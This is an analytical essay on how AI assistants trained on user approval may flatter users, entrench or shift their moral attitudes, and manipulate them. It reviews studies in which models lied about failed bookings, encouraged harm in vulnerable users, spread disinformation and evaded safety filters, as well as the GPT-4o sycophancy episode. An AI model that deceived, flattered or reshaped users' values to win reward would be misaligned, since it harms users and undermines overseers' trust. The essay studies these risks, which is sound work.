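Tomašev and colleagues conclude that total error always rises with α, so any fixed level of influence above zero adds error. This follows almost directly from their model's setup. The assistant learns only from Ana's past values, so when the environment keeps moving in one direction, pulling her towards its estimate pulls her backwards. An assistant that helped her understand a new situation would need a different rule.

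The lag can also grow because the assistant controls what Ana learns. In another extension, she sees a mixture of the real environment and the assistant's value model. With an equal mixture, her lag in the example rises from 0.08 to 0.18, again with no change in the gap. This is like showing her a biased selection of true accounts, except that the mixture slows her down without any intention to mislead.

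These figures assume that E drifts steadily in one direction. In the simulations, E takes a random walk, so its steps partly cancel. Tomašev and colleagues treat the steady case as a lower bound on the error, but it isn't one for a pure random walk. With random steps of 0.002 and the same rates, the two update rules give a typical lag of about 0.0064 without the assistant's influence and 0.0085 with it, so influence increases the lag by about a third instead of doubling it.

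### Lock-in

Lock-in means that a user's attitudes stay at, or return to, an earlier state that she would otherwise have left. So far, Ana's assistant has moved her away from her scruple, but the same influence can also hold her to it. Suppose the assistant has learned correctly that she objects to kind lies, and then a friend's illness makes her doubt that rule. The assistant's estimate still reflects her old view, so every reminder of "her values" works against the change.

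Tomašev and colleagues suddenly shifted the environment and measured how long simulated users took to recover. Recovery took longer when α was high, and much longer when λ was also low. In one run, the shift came at step 30 of 150. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 appeared to be trapped.

It would probably have escaped if the run had been longer. Under the paper's equations, with its default values for λ and w, about 37 per cent of the displacement remains at the end of the run when α = 0.5, compared with 6 per cent when α = 0.1. After another 480 steps the first figure would fall below 1 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system settles for any positive rates, and that the effects of a passing shock die away. Lock-in after a shock is therefore only a delay in this model, but it may still matter a great deal, because a step has no fixed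 length and a delay of 20 years would cover much of Ana's adult life.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how lock-in can be permanent. In its model, users try to estimate some true quantity from their own observations. An AI system collects their beliefs and reports the result back to them. Each round makes everyone more confident because users treat this report as independent evidence, even though it partly reflects their own beliefs. Let a be the weight the system gives each user's belief, b the weight each user gives the system's, and n the number of users. If n·a·b is greater than 1, beliefs fail to converge on the truth, and in the paper's numerical runs everyone became confident of something false.

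With one user, permanent lock-in would require a times b to exceed 1, so at least one side would have to give the other's belief more weight than its own. With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Lock-in therefore looks less likely for Ana alone than for a large population that shares one system. Still, the double counting could easily happen to her. If the assistant tells her that a softened reply fits her values, she may take this as a second opinion, even though the assistant's view comes from drafts she let through.

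Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when new model versions arrived, which fits the hypothesis, but they could not rule out other causes and call for randomised trials. The variety of concepts people mention is also only loosely related to what they approve of.

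There is better evidence that an assistant's model of its user's values goes out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 language models six months of conversation with simulated users whose preferences had sometimes changed after a life event. The user mentioned the event but didn't say what she now preferred. The models then chose among five replies, and the best model chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the reply that matched the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong replies. That reply made up 29.2 per cent of errors on average, compared with an expected 25 per cent, so the bias towards old preferences was consistent but small. The models were also poor at identifying preferences that hadn't changed.

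Adding a sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 and 22 percentage points. In Tomašev's model, λ may be low when Ana changes quietly and much higher when she announces the change. But these systems don't seem to keep a running average. They did no better overall when the history contained more expressions of the new preference than of the old one, and they did worse in two of the three sets of conversations.

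Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. After 17.5 per cent of the events they had planned, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This suggests that preferences can change too suddenly for a slow average to follow. However, these were everyday preferences about things like food, work and risk, and moral attitudes may be more stable.

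### The trust trap

A user who notices that her assistant misunderstands her can stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues represent this with a probability of use that falls as the gap grows:

P = exp(−γ(V − M)²)

Here γ, set to 5, measures how sensitive the user is to the gap. In the example with steady drift, the gap is 0.02, so P is about 99.8 per cent. P stays there when her lag grows from 0.04 to 0.2, because the formula doesn't include the lag. The paper calls this a "trust trap", in which the user keeps relying on an assistant that agrees with her even when both of them have lost touch with their surroundings.

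Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape. If the assistant flatters her, she may not notice the gap, so the model multiplies γ by 1 − s, where s runs from 0 for no sycophancy to almost 1. For a gap of 0.5 on the model's usual scale from −1 to 1, the chance of use is 29 per cent when s = 0 and 78 per cent when s = 0.8.

The equations leave out part of the trap. Tomašev and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which trust leads to use and use leads to influence. But in the rule they simulate, the assistant influences Ana's standards at rate α no matter how often she uses it. Her use affects only how well the two of them do, because she delegates tasks to it.

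We can make the assistant's influence depend on how much Ana uses it by replacing α with αP. In her first case, both rates are 0.1, and converting her ten-point scale to the model's range turns her initial gap of six points into 1.2. She now ends at about 6.9 instead of 5, because she hardly uses the assistant while its estimate is badly wrong, and by the time she trusts it, it has learned most of what she thinks. With sycophancy at s = 0.9, she uses it much more from the start and ends at about 5.4. In this version, being able to notice a bad estimate protects her standards, but sycophancy removes most of that protection.

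How well people notice is an empirical question. Cheng and colleagues found that people's extra trust in the agreeing chatbot extended to its moral integrity, which fits a high s. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted a system less when it both agreed with them and was very friendly, because it struck them as inauthentic or manipulative. If obvious flattery puts people off, s would depend on how skilfully the assistant flatters.

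Warning Ana may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability instead of averaging her opinion with the chatbot's. She can still spiral into false beliefs, and knowing about the sycophancy reduces the risk without removing it. If she knows, a chatbot that makes only true statements is more effective at misleading her than one that makes things up. The model is about factual beliefs, so it applies to Ana only as far as her approval of kind lies depends on them.

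### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has estimated α or λ for a real user and a real assistant. The experiments on moral attitudes did not measure how far people move per step towards an assistant's changing picture of them. All the results here come from equations and simulations with rates that Tomašev and colleagues chose. The model also assumes that everyone has the same rates and that influence grows in proportion to distance. Someone at 8 may take a suggestion of 7 seriously but dismiss a suggestion of 2. A badly mistaken assistant would then move her less than the model predicts, or might even move her in the opposite direction.

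The assumption about E matters most for a subjectivist. Tomašev and colleagues measure how well people are doing by their distance from E, so a user who lags behind it counts as maladapted. On simple subjectivism, no outside set of values can show that Ana is behind. The researchers say they make no ethical claims, and they acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change. If a society were losing its respect for human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

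The subjectivist can keep the equations by letting E stand for where Ana's own experience would lead her, whether or not she ought to go there. Her lag is then 0.04 without the assistant's influence and 0.08 with it, and the difference of 0.04 measures only that influence. We would need some other standard to say whether the influence was bad.

The subjectivist could instead let E stand for Ana's idealised attitudes, so that lagging behind E would be a real mistake. But on versions that start from what Ana is like now, changing her dispositions can also change the ideal. Tomašev and colleagues have an extension for a similar problem, in which a society's norms are drawn towards what its members currently value. Suppose we apply it to Ana alone, with her ideal drawn towards her present attitudes at the same rate as she learns from it. Compared with an ideal that doesn't depend on her, hers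 moves at half the speed without the assistant's influence, and at a third of the speed when α equals λ. Her lag is then a poor measure of the assistant's effect, because the assistant has slowed both her and the standard.

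## Why training can reward an assistant for changing what its user approves of

In Tomašev's model, the assistant pulls Ana towards its estimate at a fixed rate, whether or not this improves its score. Real assistants get their habits from training, which makes behaviour more common when it scores well. If Ana's approval is part of the score, an assistant can score higher by learning what she approves of, or by getting her to approve of things that are easier to provide.

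### Side effects and selection

In reinforcement learning, a program tries responses, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Suppose a developer trains Ana's assistant on her thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some of its drafts come with a note saying that a white lie is kind. If those drafts get more thumbs-up clicks, such notes become more common over time.

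The notes may have spread because Ana likes hearing that she is kind and immediately clicks thumbs-up. They may also weaken her objection to white lies, but that is a side effect, because they would have spread even if her standards had never changed. Alternatively, the notes may irritate her at first, but after months of them she approves of drafts she would once have rejected, and the total number of thumbs-up rises. In that case, training has favoured the notes *because* they changed her standards.

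The two cases differ in whether the notes would still have raised the score if Ana's standards had stayed fixed. Neither case requires the assistant to intend anything, because the algorithm only compares scores. Breeders produced friendlier dogs in a similar way, without any dog planning to be friendly.

Researchers described this problem for recommender systems before chatbots were common. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) consider a system that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Its designers want it to learn about its users, but it could also raise its score by changing them. This incentive is "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it, and a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated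 a simple media recommender and found that a standard algorithm learned to make recommendations that shifted its users' preferences about content.

### A model in which the person's judgement can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) provide a general framework in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed function that scores each step. In their *dynamic reward* version, a person gives the scores, and the scoring function depends on her "cognitive state", θ. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and so change how she will score the next action.

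Ana's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It covers much more than moral attitudes, so a system that puts her in a good mood has changed θ without changing her standards.

Carroll and colleagues count a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as influencing her if her cognitive state develops differently than it would if the assistant always did nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences her.

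The definition of an influence incentive also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that only rewards acting at random. If random actions happen to change the person, every best policy influences her, even though her reactions don't affect the score. Some earlier definitions would exclude this case, but theirs includes it because accidental changes aren't always milder than changes that raise the system's score. A system can therefore have an influence incentive even when training doesn't reward the change.

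The baseline is also hard to apply to an assistant. For Ana's assistant, doing nothing could mean leaving her drafts blank or passing her own wording through unchanged, and she might develop differently in each case. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is often hard to say what inaction would be.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him go back to his old self. He scores being shown them at −100 before he changes and +100 afterward. Suppose his old self scores doing nothing at 10 a step.

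We still have to decide which Bob's scores to add up. Let r(a, θ) be the score he gives action a in cognitive state θ, let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be his states just before each action, and let θ<sub>end</sub> be his state after the last one. Two of the possible objectives are:

real-time reward = r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + r(a₃, θ₃) + …

final reward = r(a₁, θ<sub>end</sub>) + r(a₂, θ<sub>end</sub>) + r(a₃, θ<sub>end</sub>) + …

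The real-time objective scores each action by Bob's view when the system takes it, while the final objective scores all of them by the view he ends up with. Here are the totals:

| Number of steps | Real-time, influencing | Real-time, doing nothing | Final, influencing | Final, doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 30 |

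Under real-time reward, influencing Bob increases the total reward only if there are at least three steps. The first showing reduces the reward by 100 because it is scored by the view Bob holds at the time. The second only offsets that loss, and each later one adds to the total. Under final reward, influence increases the total from the first step, because Bob's original view is never used to score anything.

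A simple subjectivist could defend either real-time reward or final reward, since both are based on Bob's attitudes. Real-time reward adds up verdicts that were each true when Bob gave them. Final reward fits Stevenson's reading of moral words, on which a person judges past acts by the attitudes he has while speaking. Either objective can still reward a system for replacing Bob's attitudes.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, the case for changing Bob because he gains more than he loses assumes we can measure the scores of both Bobs on one scale. Another of their examples shows how much depends on this assumption. Before she changes, a person scores inaction at 5 and interference at 0. Afterwards, she scores inaction at 25 and interference at 20. She prefers inaction by the same margin in both states. But a system that interferes twice and then stops earns 0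 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for three steps of inaction. Interfering earns more because it raises both her scores by 20, even though she preferred inaction throughout.

An assistant could gain from Ana in this way without changing how she ranks honest and dishonest drafts. If it did change her standards, it would probably make them more permissive, because it earns reward from her approval and fewer drafts would fail. But it would have no reason to weaken a strict standard that it can easily satisfy.

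We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same structure as Bob's, in which a digital trainer nudges Diana to get off the sofa. She objects to the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she has energy. Many people who would protect Bob from his recommender would let the trainer continue.

### Which training methods resemble these objectives

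Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to the reward used to train recommender systems with reinforcement learning. That reward is usually engagement, such as a click, which the user provides in whatever state she is in at the time. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings after every reply would be similar.

They compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people rate a response after reading it, when any flattery or omission has already affected them. A rating for a whole conversation is even closer to the final objective, since the user gives it after everything the assistant has said. These are only analogies, and they rest on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system's record of the user reveals her cognitive state.

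What training rewards also depends on who rates the responses. Developers often pay people other than the assistant's users to compare responses, and training then rewards whatever persuades those raters. The assistant may still change what Ana approves of when she uses it, but only as a side effect, because training didn't reward it for changing her. Training can select for such changes, in Ana or in users like her, only if users' own later reactions affect the reward.

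### Long horizons

Training adds up reward over a number of steps called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for simple cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and she cannot return to the first state after leaving it. If the system could earn a higher long-run average reward after changing her than it could without changing her, then every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change her.

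Changing what a user approves of loses the assistant a limited amount of reward, while the gain continues for as long as the system keeps collecting reward. Suppose Ana approves of 80 per cent of honest drafts, since some strike her as blunt. At first she approves of only 20 per cent of softened ones, but after 50 of them her standard changes and she approves of 90 per cent. By softening its drafts, the assistant loses an average of 0.6 approvals on each of the first 50, or 30 in total, and then gains 0.1 on each later draft. It breaks even after another 300. At ten messages a day, softening earns more approval than honesty if the assistant is trained to maximise approval over more than 35 days.

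The example also shows that the incentive can be fragile. Many training methods discount later rewards. If each draft counts for 0.4 per cent less than the one before, the early losses outweigh all the later gains, however long the assistant runs. The theorem is about the undiscounted sum of rewards, so it doesn't apply when later rewards are discounted.

It also assumes that the change is permanent. That isn't true of Bob, who recovers whenever the system stops influencing him, although influencing him still increases the total reward. If Ana's friends kept persuading her to value honesty again, her assistant would have to keep sending drafts she dislikes, and it might lose more reward on those drafts than it gained by changing her standards.

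### Why short horizons don't solve the problem

These results might suggest that developers should train assistants to maximize only the reward for the next response, which Carroll and colleagues call the *myopic* objective. This would remove the incentive to influence Bob under real-time reward, because the first showing lowers the reward by 100 and the system ignores later rewards. It would also stop Ana's assistant from giving up 30 approvals now to get more later.

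Their counterexample is clickbait. As an illustration, suppose a trusting user rates an ordinary article 5 and clickbait 8, but the clickbait leaves her disillusioned and she rates everything after it 1. A system that maximizes only the next rating will show her clickbait and damage her trust. Over three steps, ordinary articles would total 15 and starting with clickbait would total 10, so a system that maximizes the three-step total would avoid clickbait and keep her trust.

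By the test above, the loss of trust is a side effect, because the system gains from the click and would gain just as much if the user's trust survived. Bob's recommender under real-time reward, however, gains from the change itself. Shortening the horizon therefore helps with cases like Bob's and makes cases like clickbait worse, while lengthening it does the reverse. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and they warn that a system with a longer horizon might learn to make people addicted instead.

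Under final reward, a short horizon doesn't even help Bob. One step is enough to change him, and the changed Bob does the scoring.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but based each choice on its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer keeps deploying such a system and retraining its predictions on the results, and the predictions become accurate, the system will tend towards the policy that long-horizon training would have produced. The same would apply to an assistant that wrote one message at a time but chose each by its predicted effect on whether the user would renew her subscription.

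### Training language models on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards a chatbot for its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with especially good feedback and away from those with especially bad feedback, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

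They built four kinds of setting, with about 128,000 opening situations in all. The last column applies the distinction between selection and side effects.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned | Did the reward depend on changing the user? |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like conversation wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it | No, the user already wanted to |
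| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | Yes, it depended on a false belief or a new plan |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks | Yes, users who tried it gave better ratings later |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | No, the user already held it |

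These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Before training, the model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the smoking-type cases. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

The smoking case is the closest to Bob's. The user starts out undecided, the chatbot's advice changes what he does, and that changes his later ratings. But Williams and colleagues had arranged for users who took the harmful action to enjoy it, which they admit is unrealistic. Also, the chatbot changed the user's decision about one action, and nobody measured whether it changed his moral views.

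In the therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues had only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement, and described those users in ways that hinted at gullibility or dependence. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice, because this earned the highest score. This matters for personalised alignment because information that would help an assistant follow its user's standards can also help it identify the users whose approval is easiest to win by bad means. The researchers expect the effect to be worse if a developer trains a separate model for each user.

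Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference after training, and none when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

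When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive users for their own supposed good. They caution against treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its replies. The training hadn't used written reasoning, so the chatbot may have been justifying habits that the rewards had already created.

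These experiments are two years old, used small models, and had no human users. They also provide little evidence about long horizons. Most conversations had one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. For evidence from people, the researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Those evaluators misjudged the answers without lowering their standards for what counts as correct.

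### What later work has added

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The results extend those of Williams and colleagues to settings where an audience chooses between rivals, which resembles the market for assistants. But a simulated voter who chooses a different candidate after reading disinformation may only have acquired a false belief, without changing what they approve of.

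Other recent work asks why training on approval makes models more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence was observational, so it wasn't clear whether the learned reward, the algorithm that maximises it, or both caused the problem. The paper tries to trace how people's comparisons produce a biased reward and how that reward affects the model's behaviour. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) credits Shapira and colleagues with a formal account of the mechanism. In their account, if replies that endorse the user's view already tend to get high rewards, the reward model learns to reward endorsement itself, and further training amplifies the effect.

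Training can greatly exaggerate a slight preference among raters. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If k is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of one reply over another by exp(r/k), where r is the first reply's advantage in reward. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply over an otherwise equal one 55 per cent of the time. The usual reward model turns this into an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If k is 0.1, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 88 per cent of the time.

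*Via Negativa* goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a choice between two replies can't express everything the rater cares about. More data of the same kind would repeat the same bias, but that doesn't show that all preference data would. Raters who see a conversation's consequences a month later, or who don't know which view the user holds, may not share the bias.

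### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

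The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says users' ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This fits the study of Claude.ai, in which users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations where they were handing moral judgements to the assistant.

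The checks before release depended partly on the same kind of approval. When OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the positive results. An evaluator who relies on users' approval is unlikely to notice this kind of fault in a system trained on that approval.

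The episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would be. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update was available for only a few days, and nobody reported measuring whether it changed users' moral attitudes.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a reasonable response to the clickbait problem, in which people enjoy flattery today and regret it next month. But the analysis by Carroll and colleagues implies that it could strengthen the incentive to change what users approve of. If an assistant's reward depends on how satisfied Ana is in a year, the assistant can earn more by making her easier to satisfy. Whether it would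 learn to do so depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction and uses the measurements in training.

### From winning approval to changing moral standards

There is fairly strong evidence, at least from simulations, that training can teach a model to win approval by flattery, omission and lies. But no one has yet shown that training has taught a model to change people's moral standards because doing so wins approval. Experiments such as those by Lyu and colleagues show that chatbots can change people's moral judgements, though the researchers told those chatbots what to argue for.

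There are reasons to doubt that training would teach an assistant to change its user's standards. If Ana's standard takes a year to change, the training algorithm has to connect a thumbs-up in December with notes from the previous spring, even though thousands of other things have also affected her ratings. Flattery raises her ratings sooner, so the assistant will probably learn it first. Once it has learned to flatter Ana, changing her standards may gain it little more approval.

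But the delay can be shorter than a year. In Lyu's experiments, 20 short discussions shifted people's judgements. If users rate whole conversations, a single training episode can include both an early argument and the rating it improves. This seems more plausible than an assistant persuading its user over many months, and developers could look for it now.

To test whether users' ratings reward an assistant for changing their moral standards, researchers would have to measure those standards separately from approval. They could train two assistants from the same starting model, one on users' own ratings and the other on ratings from people who hold the users' original standards and haven't talked to the assistant. They would test users' standards before and after they used the assistants. If standards moved further among users of the first assistant, that would suggest that their ratings had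 rewarded the change. A higher average rating alone wouldn't show this, since users might have become more cheerful or generous.

Messages that users dislike at first would be even more informative. Ana used to rewrite the softened drafts, so an assistant that learned only from her immediate reactions would have stopped offering them. If training made such messages more common anyway, and they raised later ratings only among users whose standards had changed, neither immediate approval nor flattery could explain the result. The simplest explanation would be that the assistant had learned to keep offering softened drafts despite Ana's disapproval until she changed her mind.

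## Telling moral learning from manipulation when the user's attitudes are the standard

An assistant that kept offering Ana drafts she disliked until she stopped minding would strike most people as manipulative. But friends, books and arguments also change people's moral views, and people are often glad of it. Someone who believes in an independent moral truth can tell good influence from bad partly by whether it moves people toward that truth. A subjectivist needs another test, perhaps how the change came about or what the person thinks of it.

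Ana's cousin Marta also used to think it wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings, but she changed her mind in a way that seems fine. Marta's dying aunt asked whether anyone was looking after her garden. Marta told her truthfully that it had gone to weeds, and her aunt cried. For weeks afterwards Marta argued about it with a friend who thought she had been cruel, and she eventually decided that some kind lies are right. She is glad she changed her mind. Ana and Marta now hold much the same attitude, so a subjectivist who wants to treat the two changes differently can't do so on the basis of their current attitudes towards such lies.

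### Endorsement afterwards and beforehand

The easiest criterion to apply is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. Marta does, but if Ana has decided that she used to be a prig, she does too, and the criterion counts both changes as learning. It can also exclude changes that we would want to allow. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck's sympathy for Jim may be the start of a moral view that he will later be glad to hold, but he doesn't endorse it yet.

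We could instead ask whether the person would have endorsed the change beforehand. Ana would not have, so this criterion counts her assistant's influence as manipulation. But it also counts the influence of Marta's friend as manipulation, because Marta would once have called kind lies cowardly. People who change their minds about a moral question usually disapproved of the new view beforehand, so the criterion would count most moral learning as manipulation.

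It works better to ask whether the user would have agreed in advance to the way her mind was changed, whatever she ended up believing. Marta would have agreed that a painful experience and a long argument with a friend might change her mind, but Ana would not have agreed to let an assistant wear her down with drafts.

Noggle's *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995) gives one example that supports this version and another that undermines it. Hansel is easily distracted at work and would like to want to work. He can't produce that desire by deciding to have it, so he arranges to be conditioned, and most of us would say that the resulting desire is his own. In the other example, a psychologist conditions Gretel to want to come back to his laboratory for more conditioning. She comes back and consents, but her consent hardly makes the next set of desires her own, because the psychologist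 produced the consent too.

An assistant could do something similar outside a laboratory. After a month of notes about kindness, it asks Ana whether she would like help being less rigid, and she says yes. She endorses the method before most of the change happens, but after the influence has begun.

### Reasons she could inspect

Whether a change in someone's attitudes is learning or manipulation may depend on whether it came about through reasons the person could examine. *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire* (Birks and Douglas, 2017) describes a man who has just made a cup of tea and a woman who stops him drinking it because she thinks caffeine is bad for him. She might pour the tea into a plant pot, release a spray that removes his desire for it, or hypnotise him so that he believes he changed his mind on a whim. Or she might tell him, correctly, that tea is bad for his health, so that he no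 longer wants it. The spray and the hypnosis seem objectionable in a way that the warning does not, although all three remove the same desire.

Birks and Douglas consider several explanations of the difference. They find it most plausible that the warning engages his own autonomous thought, whereas the spray and the hypnosis interfere with it. Another explanation is that the spray bypasses his senses, but hypnosis works through them. A third is that he can't resist the spray, but a persuasive reason may be just as hard to resist.

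Marta does well by this criterion, since she spent weeks thinking about what her friend said. Ana's case is mixed. She could have examined the note that called the lie kind, and her friend's delight was evidence that softening replies pleases people. But she sent the first softened reply because she was in a hurry, and some of what followed was surely habit.

Noggle thinks that habit can move someone without changing what she believes. In his theory, repeated reward can create a "quasi-belief", which produces desires as a belief would, but which she can't find by introspection or correct by argument. For example, a week after cutting himself with a knife while opening a box, he reached for the knife again and felt an urge to pull his hand away, though he still thought the risk was small. Similarly, children who are convinced that they should raise the glove to catch a baseball still flinch.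 Noggle calls a desire "alien" if the quasi-belief behind it contradicts something the person believes.

Suppose a year of warm replies has left Ana with the quasi-belief that softened messages keep her friends close. Her new wish to soften things is alien if she believes her friendships would survive honesty. But the wish counts as her own if she believes she would lose friends by being honest, even though the same drafts produced it. Noggle accepts this kind of result. He says we could condition someone against his will without giving him an alien desire, and that we would probably still have wronged him. So whether Ana's attitude is her own and whether her assistant treated her properly are separate questions, and answering one may not help answer the other.

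Noggle also explains how we might find out what someone has learned from conditioning. Suppose a colleague gives Hansel a cookie whenever he works hard. If Hansel was famished at the time, he will have learned to connect work with food and will work harder when hungry. If he was well fed and enjoyed the cookie as a sign of recognition, hunger will make no difference. Similarly, if Ana tolerates white lies mainly on days when she is busy, that is probably partly because the drafts save her effort. Noggle's theory is about desires, though, and stably approving of a kind of conduct involves more than wanting to engage in it.

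Inspecting the reasons offers little protection if someone else has selected them. Ana can examine every reason an assistant gives her, even if it shows her a biased selection of true accounts. The criterion also works poorly for good influences that involve little argument. Marta's friend argued with her, but seeing her aunt cry probably influenced her more.

Birks and Douglas themselves doubt that interfering with autonomous thought is always an extra wrong. They start from Joseph Raz's view that acting autonomously is valuable only when the ends are acceptable, so autonomy adds no value to torturing kittens. They suggest that the value of autonomous thought may be conditional in a similar way. If it is, we need to know which thoughts are worth protecting before we can object to bypassing them, and a subjectivist can judge that only by somebody's attitudes.

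### Learning how the attitude arose

The last criterion is whether the person would keep the attitude if she learned where it came from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, which Elster called an adaptive preference. The fox's wants have shrunk to fit what he can get, without his awareness. He has learned nothing about grapes, and he hasn't deliberately trained himself to want less, as a Stoic might. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it tends to reverse when the option becomes available, while a preference based on experience usually doesn't.

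This suggests an experiment on Ana. For a few months, the assistant could offer her an honest draft and a softened one side by side, without comment, so that honesty took no more effort than lying. If her old objection came back, she had probably come to tolerate lying because it was easier. If her tolerance lasted, that still wouldn't show the change was good, since the effects of thorough indoctrination also last.

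In a 1991 paper, John Christman argued that a person's autonomy with respect to a desire depends on how the desire developed. She is autonomous if she did not resist that process when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of both self-deception and influences that inhibit self-reflection.

If Ana saw a record of her year, she would learn that she rewrote 18 of the first 20 softened drafts but only 2 of the latest 20, and that nearly every draft came with a note calling the lie kind. She might be appalled, or she might not mind. She might also resent the process but keep the attitude. She would then fail Christman's condition, which is about resisting the process, but pass the criterion as I first put it. Marta has nothing comparable to discover, because she knows how she came to change her mind.

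This seems to me the best of the four criteria. It can catch influence that Ana never noticed, and it doesn't require Marta to have approved of her new view before she held it. But every one of the criteria depends on something that an assistant could affect:

| Criterion | Ana | Marta | What an assistant could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses the change afterwards | Passes if she likes her new self | Passes | Her opinion of her old self |
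| She would have endorsed the method beforehand | Fails, if we ask her in March | Passes | Her openness to the method, if we ask her later |
| It ran through reasons she could inspect | Partly passes | Mostly passes | Which reasons she meets |
| She would not reject the attitude on learning how it arose | Unclear | Passes | What she learns, and how much it bothers her |

### The case for ignoring the history

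Some philosophers think that the history of an attitude doesn't matter in itself. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he actually wants, whatever that is. One objection is that a person gains nothing by satisfying a desire that someone else has artificially aroused. An example is a man who, after a night of television advertising, wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair.

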